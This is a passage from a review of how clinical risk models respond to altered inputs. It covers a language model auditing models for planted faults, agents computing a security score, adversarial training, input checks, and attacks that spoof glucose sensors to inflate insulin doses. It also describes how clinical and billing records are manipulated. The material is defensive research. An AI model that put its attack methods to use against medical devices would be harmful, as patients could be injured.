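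It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The missed fault reversed the effect of a spatial perception disorder. That effect was originally 0.29 log-odds, the smallest of those reversed, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Planting the same fault at several sizes would show more precisely the size at which detection begins to fail.

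A script written for this task found all 24 faults. Liu and Yang point out that the comparison is uneven, because the script's writers knew the three kinds of fault and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions also named the three kinds of fault. The experiment therefore does not show how well either would find a fault that nobody had described in advance.

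The language model also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all. For 1,089 of them, a program could check the claim against the audited model. A step, for example, passed if the model's average log-odds jumped by at least 0.25 at the reported point. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail, but 655 did, or 60%. They later sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
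|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Present for some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Calling 60% of the reports false would therefore be wrong, because most of the failures reflected real effects. Some of these small effects could still matter. A step of 0.2 log-odds fails the check but raises a risk from 18% to 21%, enough to cross a 20% threshold. However, Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results, so the 15% figure is less reliable than it would be if they had defined them in advance.

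The long lists are a practical problem for a hospital. Runs on clean models produced an average of 17.3 reports, compared with 10.0 for flawed models. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines accounted for most of them, at about 19 and 23 per run, because their predictions change in steps. The planted fault came first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help users who already knew there was a fault. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of these the first problem listed was not in the model. Each report therefore needs checking, which a program can do by querying the model again.

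Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A correct description of a model can therefore fit patients poorly, because the model has learned noise along with real patterns.

The paper lists further limits. The study used one language model and one dataset. Because the dataset is public, GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on the trial's results. The planted faults were artificial and mostly large. The check measured average behaviour, but many reports concerned a particular kind of patient. The plan was in a private repository, so outsiders could not see it before the study.

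### The Security Posture Score

Some testers combine several measures into one number. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses the Security Posture Score, which he introduced in a companion preprint:

score = 100 × (0.35*g* + 0.25*m* + 0.20*c* + 0.20*b*).

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The first, *g*, is 1 minus the fall in AUC after one gradient step. The second, *m*, is high if an outsider cannot tell whose records the developers used for training, so it measures privacy, not prediction flips. Calibration, *c*, is 1 minus 12 times the average gap between predicted and observed risk. For *b*, a program moves a patient's record in steps towards the nearest patient with the opposite outcome and counts the steps until the prediction changes, up to 100. A score of 80 or more is rated "production", 65 to 80 "conditional", and anything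 lower "not recommended".

Eniolade calculated reference scores for three models that diagnose breast cancer and three that predict intensive-care mortality. The hardened models were also trained on altered records.

| Model | Gradient step | Privacy | Calibration | Boundary walk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.2 |
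| Cancer, hardened trees | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Mortality, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Mortality, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 |
| Mortality, hardened trees | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

Two scores in the first row contradict each other. The gradient step score of 0.004 means that a supposedly small change almost completely reversed the model's ranking, while the boundary score of 0.974 means that its decisions were very hard to change. The features' units could explain both. The budget for the cancer data was 0.15 in the original units, which is an enormous change for the smoothness of the cell outline, a feature that averages only about 0.1. Cell area, however, runs into the thousands, and a walk of 100 steps of 0.05 covers a distance of only 5, so most walks probably stopped long before they reached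 the boundary. Without the 20 points from the boundary score, the hardened cancer model would score 70 and drop from "production" to "conditional".

The hardened models' perfect gradient scores are also ambiguous. Tree models have no useful gradient, so the test uses the gradient of a logistic regression trained on part of the same data. Eniolade acknowledges that the hardened models may really resist the attack, or that the substitute gradient may have pointed in directions that do not affect them. Planting a weakness of known size could help show which explanation is right.

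Adding the components lets a high score on one offset a failure on another. A model with a calibration score of 0 and full marks elsewhere gets exactly 80, which is enough for "production". The logistic regression for mortality scored 0 on calibration, and its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 33.5 percentage points. A hospital that compared such predictions with a 20% threshold would treat the wrong patients even with unaltered records.

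Eniolade says the weights came from consultation with clinical informatics practitioners, compliance professionals and security researchers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he says the weights and cutoffs still need independent validation. One way to validate them would be to check whether models with higher scores lead to fewer wrong decisions in use.

The trial, run in June 2026, tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run programs, could calculate the score on their own. Each agent received a risk model, the patient data and a written procedure with the formulas and the steps of every attack. Three language models each attempted all six cases three times, for a total of 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, succeeded in 11. It stopped without writing a report in five runs, submitted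 an empty file in one, and in another had the right components but added them up to 34.84 instead of 56.84.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes to run all six cases, and its 18 runs cost about $12. Cheap, repeatable calculation is useful to a hospital without a specialist in such attacks. But the agents only had to follow instructions and get close to Eniolade's reference answers. This is a much narrower task than the stroke audit, where the language model chose its own queries and had to find a fault in the risk model. An agent that noticed the mismatched units in the cancer data and rescaled the features would probably have reported a more meaningful boundary score, but could have lost marks for it.

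## Making models steadier and rejecting bad inputs

Eniolade trained tree models partly on altered records, which is the most studied way to make predictions steadier. A hospital can also restrict the model's form, or leave the model unchanged and control which records reach it. Each method has drawbacks that often affect the sickest patients, because the record of an emergency can look just like a mistake.

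### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training records. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after the most harmful permitted change to each record:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Δ is the set of permitted changes and *y* is the patient's true outcome. The inner maximum is an attack, which the program usually approximates with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The most harmful change depends on the current parameters, so the program repeats the search after every update. The altered record keeps its original outcome, so the method assumes that no permitted change affects the patient's actual risk.

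Searching for altered records to train on takes less computation if the search ignores the rules that valid records obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training still protects against valid changes in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*. They used adversarial training on three types of network, with altered records that could break the rules, then attacked the networks with changes that had to obey them. The data concerned loans, phishing and botnets. Under attack, a network called TabTransformer identified 13.5% of the risky loans after ordinary training and 70.8% after adversarial training. For phishing sites, the share rose from 8.8% to 56.7%. Another network, VIME, improved only from 6.6% to 14.7% on the loans.

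Training on rule-breaking examples should give some protection against valid ones, since valid changes of a given size are a subset of all changes of that size. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking examples are sufficient. However, they did not train any networks on valid examples for comparison, so valid examples might have worked better.

Later tests included patient data. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five datasets, including the intensive-care survival data described earlier. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same networks again. The table gives the share of deaths each network identified in the second study. The training allowed changes up to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.3, and the attack allowed changes up to 0.5.

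| Network | Ordinary training: before and under attack | Adversarial training: before and under attack | Attack success rate, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5%, 46.0% | 77.3%, 65.2% | 39%, 16% |
| RLN | 77.5%, 60.9% | 78.0%, 66.6% | 21%, 15% |
| VIME | 72.3%, 50.3% | 72.1%, 52.3% | 30%, 27% |
| TabNet | 79.7%, 5.5% | 98.4%, 58.5% | 93%, 41% |
| STG | 77.6%, 63.6% | 62.6%, 45.1% | 18%, 28% |

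TabularBench states that adversarial training helped in all cases, but its results show STG's score under attack on these data falling from 50.3% to 45.2%. The 50.3% is probably a copying error, because VIME has the same figure and Djilani and colleagues report 63.6% for STG. The true decline was therefore probably larger.

STG still ranked patients about as well after adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues report an AUC of 0.866 before and 0.865 after. The model flagged fewer patients, and the share of flagged patients who died rose from 26% to 38%. In effect, the training had raised the decision threshold. A hospital could lower the threshold to catch the deaths the model now missed, which would also make those deaths harder to hide by altering patient data.

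TabNet probably changed in the opposite direction. It identified 98.4% of deaths, but it may have flagged most survivors too. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's detection rate to 99.4% but cut its overall accuracy from 94.6% to 70.0%. The TabTransformer results are better evidence that adversarial training works, because the attack's success rate fell by more than half while the model's AUC fell only from 0.874 to 0.869.

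Adding artificial records to the training data helped in 16 of 20 pairings of network and dataset. Cutmix, the method that most often ranked first, builds each record by taking half the features from one patient and half from another with the same outcome. In intensive care, this can combine one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic pressure. Before any attack, TabTransformer identified only 60.1% of the deaths when its adversarial training included Cutmix records.

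### What steadiness costs

A model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The invented mortality model shows how this could happen with patients. Suppose that, within both the group of survivors and the group of patients who die, the features are independent and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature's weight then equals the difference between its averages in the two groups.

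Adversarial training with a budget of ε moves every survivor's values towards those of the patients who die, and the other way round, by ε for each feature that may change. The averages end up 2ε closer together, so

new weight = old weight − 2ε, or 0 if the result is negative.

Random noise has a much smaller effect. It spreads out the values in both groups without changing their averages, so noise with a standard deviation of *s* only divides the weight by 1 + *s*². The table compares the two effects with age held fixed. For blood pressure, 0.15 standard deviations is 3 mmHg and 0.25 is 5 mmHg.

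| | Ordinary training | Random noise, 0.25 | Adversarial, 0.15 | Adversarial, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of age | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weight of systolic pressure | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weight of creatinine | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Weight of glucose | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk for a patient at 5% after all three measurements rise by 3 standard deviations | 66% | 61% | 11% | 5% |

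With a budget of 0.15, all three measurements have to move by 0.43 standard deviations, instead of 0.11, to flip the prediction for a patient at 18% risk. But the model also misses the patient in the last row, whose blood pressure has risen by 60 mmHg and whose creatinine and glucose have worsened just as much. With a budget of 0.25, which is the size of the ordinary scatter between blood pressure readings, the model uses only age. Adversarial training does this much damage because it prepares the model for errors that all push predictions in the harmful direction for every patient. A hospital worried about measurement error rather than attackers has good reason to train with realistic random noise instead.

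The linear model exaggerates the drawback of making a model steadier, because it can't become less sensitive to small changes without also becoming less sensitive to large ones. A neural network can stay nearly flat for small changes and still react to large ones. The intensive-care tests also allowed only milder changes. An ℓ₂ distance of 0.3 spread evenly over 186 features lets each feature move by only 0.022, which may be why TabTransformer and RLN still detected as many deaths as before.

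Even so, if few patients in the data had low glucose, neither the AUC nor the accuracy under attack would show that low glucose no longer affected a network's predictions. Pias and colleagues warned of this when they criticised the common measure of robustness. After any adversarial training, a hospital should therefore edit some records to make the patients sicker and check that the predicted risk still rises.

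### Protecting a model by altering its reference patients

Tabular foundation models need a different approach because their predictions depend on the reference patients a hospital supplies as well as on their parameters. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the intensive-care data. They first tried ordinary adversarial training, which updates the parameters, and then altered the reference patients while keeping the parameters fixed.

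For the second method, they divided the reference patients into five parts. The program attacked the records in one part while the model used the other four as its reference, then put the altered records back with their original outcomes. It did this for each part in turn, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack started from the unaltered record so that the changes could not accumulate beyond the budget.

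| Share of deaths identified | TabPFNv2 before and under attack | TabICL before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 70.7%, 30.8% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
| Updated parameters | 73.3%, 31.1% | 71.6%, 32.2% |
| Altered reference patients | 70.7%, 51.5% | 76.2%, 54.7% |

Updating the parameters hardly helped. Training them against a weaker attack did harm, and TabICL then identified only 14.8% of the deaths under the full attack. Altering the reference patients worked much better, although the hardened models still identified fewer deaths under attack than an STG network with no hardening (63.6%). The AUC of both hardened models fell by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

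A hospital would have to harden every new reference set, because keeping the set secret doesn't reliably protect the model. Djilani and colleagues prepared attacks using only a tenth of the reference patients and tried them on models that used the whole set. Under these attacks, TabPFNv2 identified 36.9% of the deaths, not much better than when the attacker had the whole set. TabICL identified 50.4%, so secrecy protected it more.

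### Letting risk move in one direction only

A monotonic constraint prevents predicted risk from falling as a feature increases. If *x′* has a higher value of that feature than *x* and is otherwise identical, then *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*). Tree software can enforce this by rejecting any split that would give patients with higher values a lower risk. In a neural network, keeping the weights on every path from that feature at zero or above can enforce it.

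Such a model passes the direction tests of Wu and colleagues for that feature at every possible profile, not just those tested. Lower coma scale scores are worse, so the constraint would be reversed for that feature, and the risk could not have dropped from 0.58 to 0.01 when the motor score fell. However, the constraint allows both flat curves and sharp steps, so the model may still fail to respond to a change, and a decision can still flip between 81 and 79 mmHg.

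The larger difficulty is that, for many measurements, risk is lowest in the middle of the range. Very low and very high values of blood pressure, glucose, sodium and temperature can all be dangerous. In the invented figures below, a model predicts the risk of death from systolic pressure alone. A constraint lets the predicted risk move in only one direction as pressure rises, so the model must average neighbouring groups whenever their death rates move the other way.

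| Systolic pressure | Patients | Died | Prediction if risk may only rise | Prediction if risk may only fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 mmHg | 100 | 30% | 10.4% | 30% |
| 90 to 139 mmHg | 800 | 8% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 140 mmHg or more | 100 | 15% | 15% | 8.8% |

If predicted risk can only rise as blood pressure rises, patients in shock get a prediction of 10.4%, because the model has to pool them with the 800 patients whose pressure is normal. At an alarm threshold of 20%, no patient triggers an alarm.

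The usual solution is to replace blood pressure with two features, the number of mmHg below 90 and the number above 140, each set to zero for patients outside its range. The model is constrained so that predicted risk never falls as either feature increases, and it can then reproduce all three death rates. Someone still has to choose the turning points, which may not suit every patient. A person with long-standing high blood pressure can be in danger at a pressure that is normal for others.

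Constraints can also correct a pattern that past treatment created. In the invented pneumonia figures, the model learned a risk of 6% for patients with asthma and 11% for those without, so the asthma patients fell below the 8% admission threshold and were sent home. If the model is constrained so that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk, it has to give both groups the same prediction. Because a tenth of the patients have asthma, that prediction is 10.5%, and the asthma patients are admitted. The decision is now right, but 10.5% is still far below the 30% risk they would face at home. The constrained model also predicts deaths under existing care slightly less accurately, so a developer who judges it only by accuracy on past records might remove the constraint.

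### Checks, clipping and real emergencies

A program can check a record against range and consistency rules before the model receives it. Simonetto and colleagues describe a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection. Rejection is safe in lending because a refused applicant can correct the form and apply again. A hospital has no equally safe default, because treating every invalid record as high-risk would produce false alarms, and treating it as low-risk could lead staff to miss a deteriorating patient. A person therefore has to review these records.

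Checks stop careless alterations better than careful ones. Silva and colleagues found that HopSkipJump, the boundary search described earlier, produced records with a very different distribution of values when it did not account for the structure of the data. A version constrained to follow that structure took only slightly longer to run. The attacks in the intensive-care table also satisfied every rule, so checking those rules would have stopped none of them.

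Clipping keeps the record but replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. If a hospital clips systolic pressure at 180 mmHg, a reading of 120 mistyped as 1,200 reaches the model as 180. The invented patient's predicted risk then rises from 18% to 50%, instead of to nearly 100%. This still triggers a false alarm, and staff get no warning that the reading is wrong. Clipping doesn't affect small changes within the limits, and it makes no difference to a tree model if the limits lie beyond the model's outermost cut points.

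Clipping can also hide an emergency. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death for each mg/dL of glucose below 70. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 5% has a glucose of 25, low enough to cause seizures or coma. Without clipping, the model would predict a 33% risk. If the preprocessing clips glucose at 60 because only 1% of training values were lower, the model predicts 8% and no alarm sounds. A model trained on the clipped data could not have learned that 25 is worse than 60.

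Rejecting the value can be just as dangerous as clipping it. A very low glucose reading may well be wrong, for instance because blood cells consumed the sugar while the sample stood for hours. But if two in three readings below 30 mg/dL are errors, such a reading still has a one in three chance of being real, which is enough to justify an alarm at a threshold of 20%. A finger-prick test can then show within minutes whether the patient's glucose is really that low.

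Model inputs and emergency alerts can be handled separately. The model can receive a clipped glucose value or none at all, while a simple rule checks the original reading and alerts a nurse whenever glucose is dangerously low. This rule works whether or not the risk model responds to glucose. Clipping limits should be based on the values a living patient can have rather than percentiles of the training data.

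### Detecting altered records

Rules cannot catch an altered record in which every value is valid. In 2021, Watson and Al Moubayed proposed a detector that examines how the model used the record. It relies on SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, across every order in which the features could become known. In a linear model with independent features, this equals the feature's weight times its distance from its average. A systolic pressure two standard deviations above average therefore contributes 1.0 to the invented model's log-odds.

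A model may give unusual importance to the altered parts of a record, and one detector looks for this in SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. One version of the detector learned from both genuine and altered records. Another used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reproduce it. The autoencoder was trained only on SHAP values from genuine records, so a large reproduction error would suggest tampering. A separate classifier still needed altered examples to learn how large an error should count as tampering.

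The detector was 77% accurate against LAVA, the attack on health records described earlier, on both the Boston intensive-care data and the Chinese dataset. Watson and Al Moubayed report that it beat earlier detectors by more than 10 percentage points and describe it as the first that works on health records. Its accuracy is still too low for routine use. If it is right about 77% of genuine records and 77% of altered ones, and 10 records in 1,000 are altered, it will catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 228 others, so only about 3% of its warnings will be correct.

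It is also unlikely to detect many ordinary errors, because a typing mistake can affect any feature, whereas LAVA deliberately alters the ones that matter most to the model. In the invented linear model, a change of 0.11 standard deviations in blood pressure shifts that feature's SHAP value by only 0.055, too little to stand out from the differences between patients.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. They could, for example, add a penalty for unusual SHAP values to their search. Simonetto and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only reliable defence, because all other kinds have failed against attackers who knew about them. This is a strong objection to relying on detectors against fraud, but it does not apply to accidental errors, such as those from a faulty sensor. Those errors are not designed to avoid detection, so even a simple check can remain useful against them for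 years.

### Declining to predict

A model can also decline to predict and refer the patient to a clinician, for example when the patient's predicted risk is too close to the threshold. With a budget of 0.11 standard deviations, the invented model would refer everyone with a predicted risk between 18% and about 22%, the range in which a decision can flip.

If the log-odds of a ward's patients are normally distributed with an average of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 6% of the patients fall within this band. If the hospital triples the perturbation budget to allow for blood pressure errors of about 7 mmHg, the share rises to 17%. The width of the band is harder to calculate for a neural network, because a search for input changes that flip the prediction can miss some.

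The referral band also has edges, so a small change can still move a patient from "no alarm" to "refer". This usually does less harm than a move from "no alarm" to "alarm" if the clinician examines the patient promptly. But a patient whose referral waits until morning may be worse off than one who received a wrong prediction that somebody saw at once.

Referring only the patients near the threshold would miss many of the failures that Pias and colleagues found. One network gave a patient with a serious coma score a risk of 0.01, far below its threshold of 0.22. A model can instead decline to make a prediction when a patient's profile is unlike its training data. This might have caught many of the generated patients with several abnormal vital signs, who were on average almost three times as far from the training data as ordinary test patients. But this rule would also flag real patients in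 extreme condition, so the referral has to be urgent and list the measurements that triggered it.

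## What a flipped prediction means where the output drives treatment

A prediction can lead to a referral, an alarm or an insulin dose, and the harm from a flipped prediction depends on which of these follows. An error that may do no harm if a nurse disbelieves the score could cause a coma if an insulin pump acts on it.

### From a wrong number to an injured patient

Several things have to happen before a flip hurts anyone. The prediction crosses the threshold, an alert or a dose follows (or fails to follow), nobody corrects the mistake, and the patient is worse off for the treatment given or withheld. As a rough calculation,

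expected injuries = flips × share that nobody corrects × share of those that cause harm.

Suppose 100 predictions flip and a fifth of the uncorrected flips each harm a patient. Six patients are harmed if staff correct 70% of the flips, and 20 if the system acts on its own.

Staff can catch a false alarm much more easily than a missed one. They respond to a false alarm by going to the bedside, where they can see that the patient is well. If a flipped prediction suppresses an alarm, nobody is prompted to check, so the mistake lasts until staff notice the patient's condition some other way.

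There may also be no time to check the output. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, reviewed 20 devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and rated wrong outputs from eight of them as potentially fatal. The eight include an insulin dose predictor and a monitor that surgeons watch during spinal operations. Even specialists can miss a wrong output, because healthy values vary so much between patients and some devices are used in emergencies where nobody knows the patient's history. Patients who use a device at home are less likely to notice an error.

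### False glucose readings and insulin doses

Insulin dosing is the best-studied case in which a prediction leads to treatment with little review. People with type 1 diabetes do not make insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose, so they must inject it. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that sends a reading to a phone every few minutes. Software predicts where glucose is heading and calculates a dose, which the patient approves or a pump delivers automatically. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) note in *GlucOS* that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, and that nobody can remove a dose after the pump delivers it.

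Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The data covered six patients over eight weeks, with about 2,500 test readings per patient. The attacker could change only the sensor readings, for instance by intercepting the Bluetooth signal. The goal was to make the network predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low. High meant above 125 mg/dL when fasting and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. The table gives the share of predictions that the attack pushed into the high range.

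| True level | Patient | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hardest to attack (patient 2) | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | Easiest to attack (patient 5) | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low | Hardest to attack (patient 3) | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low | Easiest to attack (patient 5) | 100% | 100% |

These changes were large. The attack could only use false readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL for fasting patients and between 180 and 499 after meals, so a true reading of 60 at least doubled. A network that receives a run of high readings ought to predict high glucose. The experiment therefore shows how completely the prediction depends on the sensor, but provides little evidence about whether the network is fragile. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their richer history produced a more robust model. The model for those patients may also have given less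 weight to recent readings, which would make it slow to react to a real rise.

The study stopped at the prediction and did not calculate doses. A common rule for correcting high glucose shows what could follow:

dose = (predicted glucose − target) / correction factor.

The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. A person with a target of 110 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 and a true glucose of 90 needs no insulin. If false readings raise the prediction to 120, the rule gives 0.2 units, which lowers glucose by about 10 mg/dL and does little harm. If they raise it to 260, the rule gives 3 units, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL when the person has only 90. Both errors flip the decision from "no insulin" to "insulin", so counting flips would treat them as equal. When the dose grows with the prediction, the size of the error matters more than whether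 it crosses the threshold.

Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, tested how false glucose readings affect insulin doses. They placed a commercial sensor in a tube of flowing glucose solution, and pumps varied the concentration to match the blood of a simulated patient. OpenAPS, an open-source program, calculated insulin doses from the readings, and each dose changed the simulated patient's glucose. For part of the run, a phone app replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones. OpenAPS recommended more insulin than it had without the false readings, with a spike at around 100 minutes.

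The average gap between the sensor reading and the true glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. Bird and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the usual performance thresholds for such sensors, so a sensor under attack might have passed a check on average accuracy. The experiment shows that false readings can pass through real hardware and lead to a larger dose, but with one simulated patient and three repeats, it cannot show how often a patient would come to harm.

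This can happen without an attacker. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026), a study of methods for filling gaps in glucose data, describes a case in which an overestimated glucose value makes the controller deliver too much insulin.

A limit on the dose can reduce the harm from a prediction based on bad data, provided that the limit does not rely on the same data. Venugopalan and colleagues paired a neural network with a simple formula that calculates an insulin dose from current glucose and recent insulin. The network can exceed the formula by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without eating. They tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a network designed to give ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the share of time that patients spent in the healthy glucose range fell from 88.44% to zero. With it, the share was 78.22%, above the 70% that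 US diabetes guidelines recommend. When the network worked properly, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, to 86.84%.

That test paired a malicious model with accurate sensor readings. If the sensor reads 260 when the true glucose level is 90, the simple formula also calls for insulin, and the limit rises with it. Venugopalan and colleagues exclude tampered sensors from the attacks they consider. They also report that no automated delivery system used a deep neural network in 2024, so the flip rates in the table do not describe the pumps patients were wearing.

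The patient is the remaining check, because the app shows the recommended dose and waits for approval in the design that *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes. A finger-prick test would expose a false reading, but the patient needs a reason to do one. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) warns that a plausible false value may look reasonable to a patient who is short of time or medical knowledge. Approval also cannot catch the error when the app fails to recommend a needed dose.

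### What the threshold implies about each direction

According to Wynants and colleagues, a treatment threshold *t* implies that a missed treatment is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless one. A hospital that treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% therefore counts one missed treatment as heavily as nine needless ones.

The same reasoning gives the cost of a flip for a particular patient. Let *C* be the harm of a needless treatment, *B* the benefit of a needed one, and *p* the patient's true risk. The expected loss from making the wrong decision is

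loss = |*p* − *t*| × (*B* + *C*).

With a threshold of 10%, *C* = 1 and *B* = 9, this gives the following figures.

| True risk | Right decision | Expected loss if it flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do not treat | 0.8 |
| 9% | Do not treat | 0.1 |
| 11% | Treat | 0.1 |
| 30% | Treat | 2 |
| 60% | Treat | 5 |

Here, a flip from "do not treat" to "treat" can cause a loss of at most 1, while a flip the other way can cause a loss of up to 9. Flips close to the threshold cause little loss in either direction, because treating and not treating have nearly the same expected value there. A search with a small budget finds these flips most easily, so a high attack success rate can go with a small clinical loss. A rare flip in a patient at 60% risk can matter more than dozens near 10%. The formula requires the patient's true risk, so a tester has to use the unaltered prediction in its place and assume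 that the model is well calibrated.

Insulin dosing has no single threshold of this kind, so *Learning from the Good Ones* assigns a weight to each change of category and multiplies it by the squared change in predicted glucose.

| Prediction without the attack | Prediction with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
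| Normal | Low | 2 |

Raising a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL scores 32 × 120², or 460,800. Lowering it from 210 to 90 scores an eighth as much. Scoring the increase as worse makes sense for a single dose, because a sudden overdose is the more urgent danger. But Elnawawy and colleagues chose the weights themselves, making each double the next, and say that specialists should ideally have set them.

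The table's weights apply to one moment at a time, so they leave out how long an error lasts. Bird and colleagues cite a recall of glucose sensors from one production line that gave falsely low readings. Patients' glucose stayed too high for days without anyone noticing, and there were reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. The table gives errors in that direction a weight of 8 or 4, but a fault that lasts three days needs a score that also accounts for how long the patient goes without enough insulin.

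### Worst-case harm and expected harm

Suppose a test of 1,000 patients finds 60 whose predictions would flip under at least one allowed change. If the change that would flip each patient's prediction occurs by accident in 1 record in 100, the expected number of accidental flips is 60 × 0.01, or 0.6. Someone who can choose the inputs could cause all 60. Which number a hospital should use depends on whether anyone has the access and the motive to make the harmful changes.

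The expected number of patients with a flip, 0.6, assumes one prediction per patient. Running the model more often brings that number closer to the 60 vulnerable patients. If the same 60 patients remain vulnerable and errors occur independently, the expected number with at least one flip in a day is 60 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), where *n* is the number of predictions per patient that day.

| Use of the model | Predictions per day | Patients with at least one flip |
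|---|---|---|
| Score read on a daily ward round | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hourly warning score | 24 | 13 |
| Controller that runs every five minutes | 288 | 57 |

For the controller, ordinary errors can flip the prediction for nearly every patient whose prediction an attacker could flip. Most of these flips would last only until the next correct reading, and a single mistaken five-minute dose is small, so the danger comes from errors that persist.

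Errors can also affect many patients at once. If a laboratory analyser has a 1% chance each day of drifting in the harmful direction for every patient, the average is still 0.6 flips a day, but on average one day in 100 has 60 flips and the others have none. The sensor recall involved a fault of this kind. An average taken over ordinary days would not have predicted it, so a hospital also needs to know how many predictions would flip if one instrument went wrong for every patient.

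### Who would alter a record on purpose

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that health care may be among the first fields to see deliberate attacks on models, because so much money depends on what a record contains. Their main example is billing in the United States. Doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each visit, and insurers, whose financial interests are opposite, increasingly use machine learning to flag suspicious claims.

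Some of the manipulation is fraud, such as upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one the patient received. Other cases are harder to judge. On its website, the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the revised claim is accurate, and the patient gets the treatment. The revised codes change the insurer's decision in the same way an adversarial perturbation would, though they were found through experience rather than a search.

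Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid that an insurer would refuse based on its risk model. The doctor could add phrases or codes known to lower the score. In their illustration, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" lowers the predicted risk of opioid abuse from high to low. A drug company might adjust patients' data after treatment if regulators accepted an algorithm's output as evidence that the drug works. Chang and colleagues add that patients may have a motive to alter data if they want a negative result because their condition carries a stigma. So may insurers, who may have the most money at stake but little access to the models.

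Payment can depend directly on a risk score. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, explains that the US agency that runs Medicare pays more for a patient with diabetes who also has congestive heart failure. Coding an illness the patient never had is fraud, but the agency allows additional diagnoses that do raise the cost of care. Either way, the code stays in the record, and a hospital model that later uses it may predict a higher risk for reasons unrelated to the patient's heart, even though nobody was trying to deceive that model.

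There is little evidence of deliberate attacks on clinical models. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, but that cruder manipulation was extremely common. Finlayson told Axios that gaming bills could count as "proto-adversarial attacks" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. The large cases involve billing fraud. Chang and colleagues describe a US prosecution with 193 defendants and $1.6 billion in losses.

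Ordinary errors are better documented than attacks, and the record includes the seven deaths in the sensor recall. Errors can also look like fraud. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* attributes upcoding in public hospitals mostly to unintentional mistakes by coders, but suggests that the motive in private hospitals might be profit. Still, the lack of reported attacks is only weakly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like a mistake and few people would have reason to investigate further.

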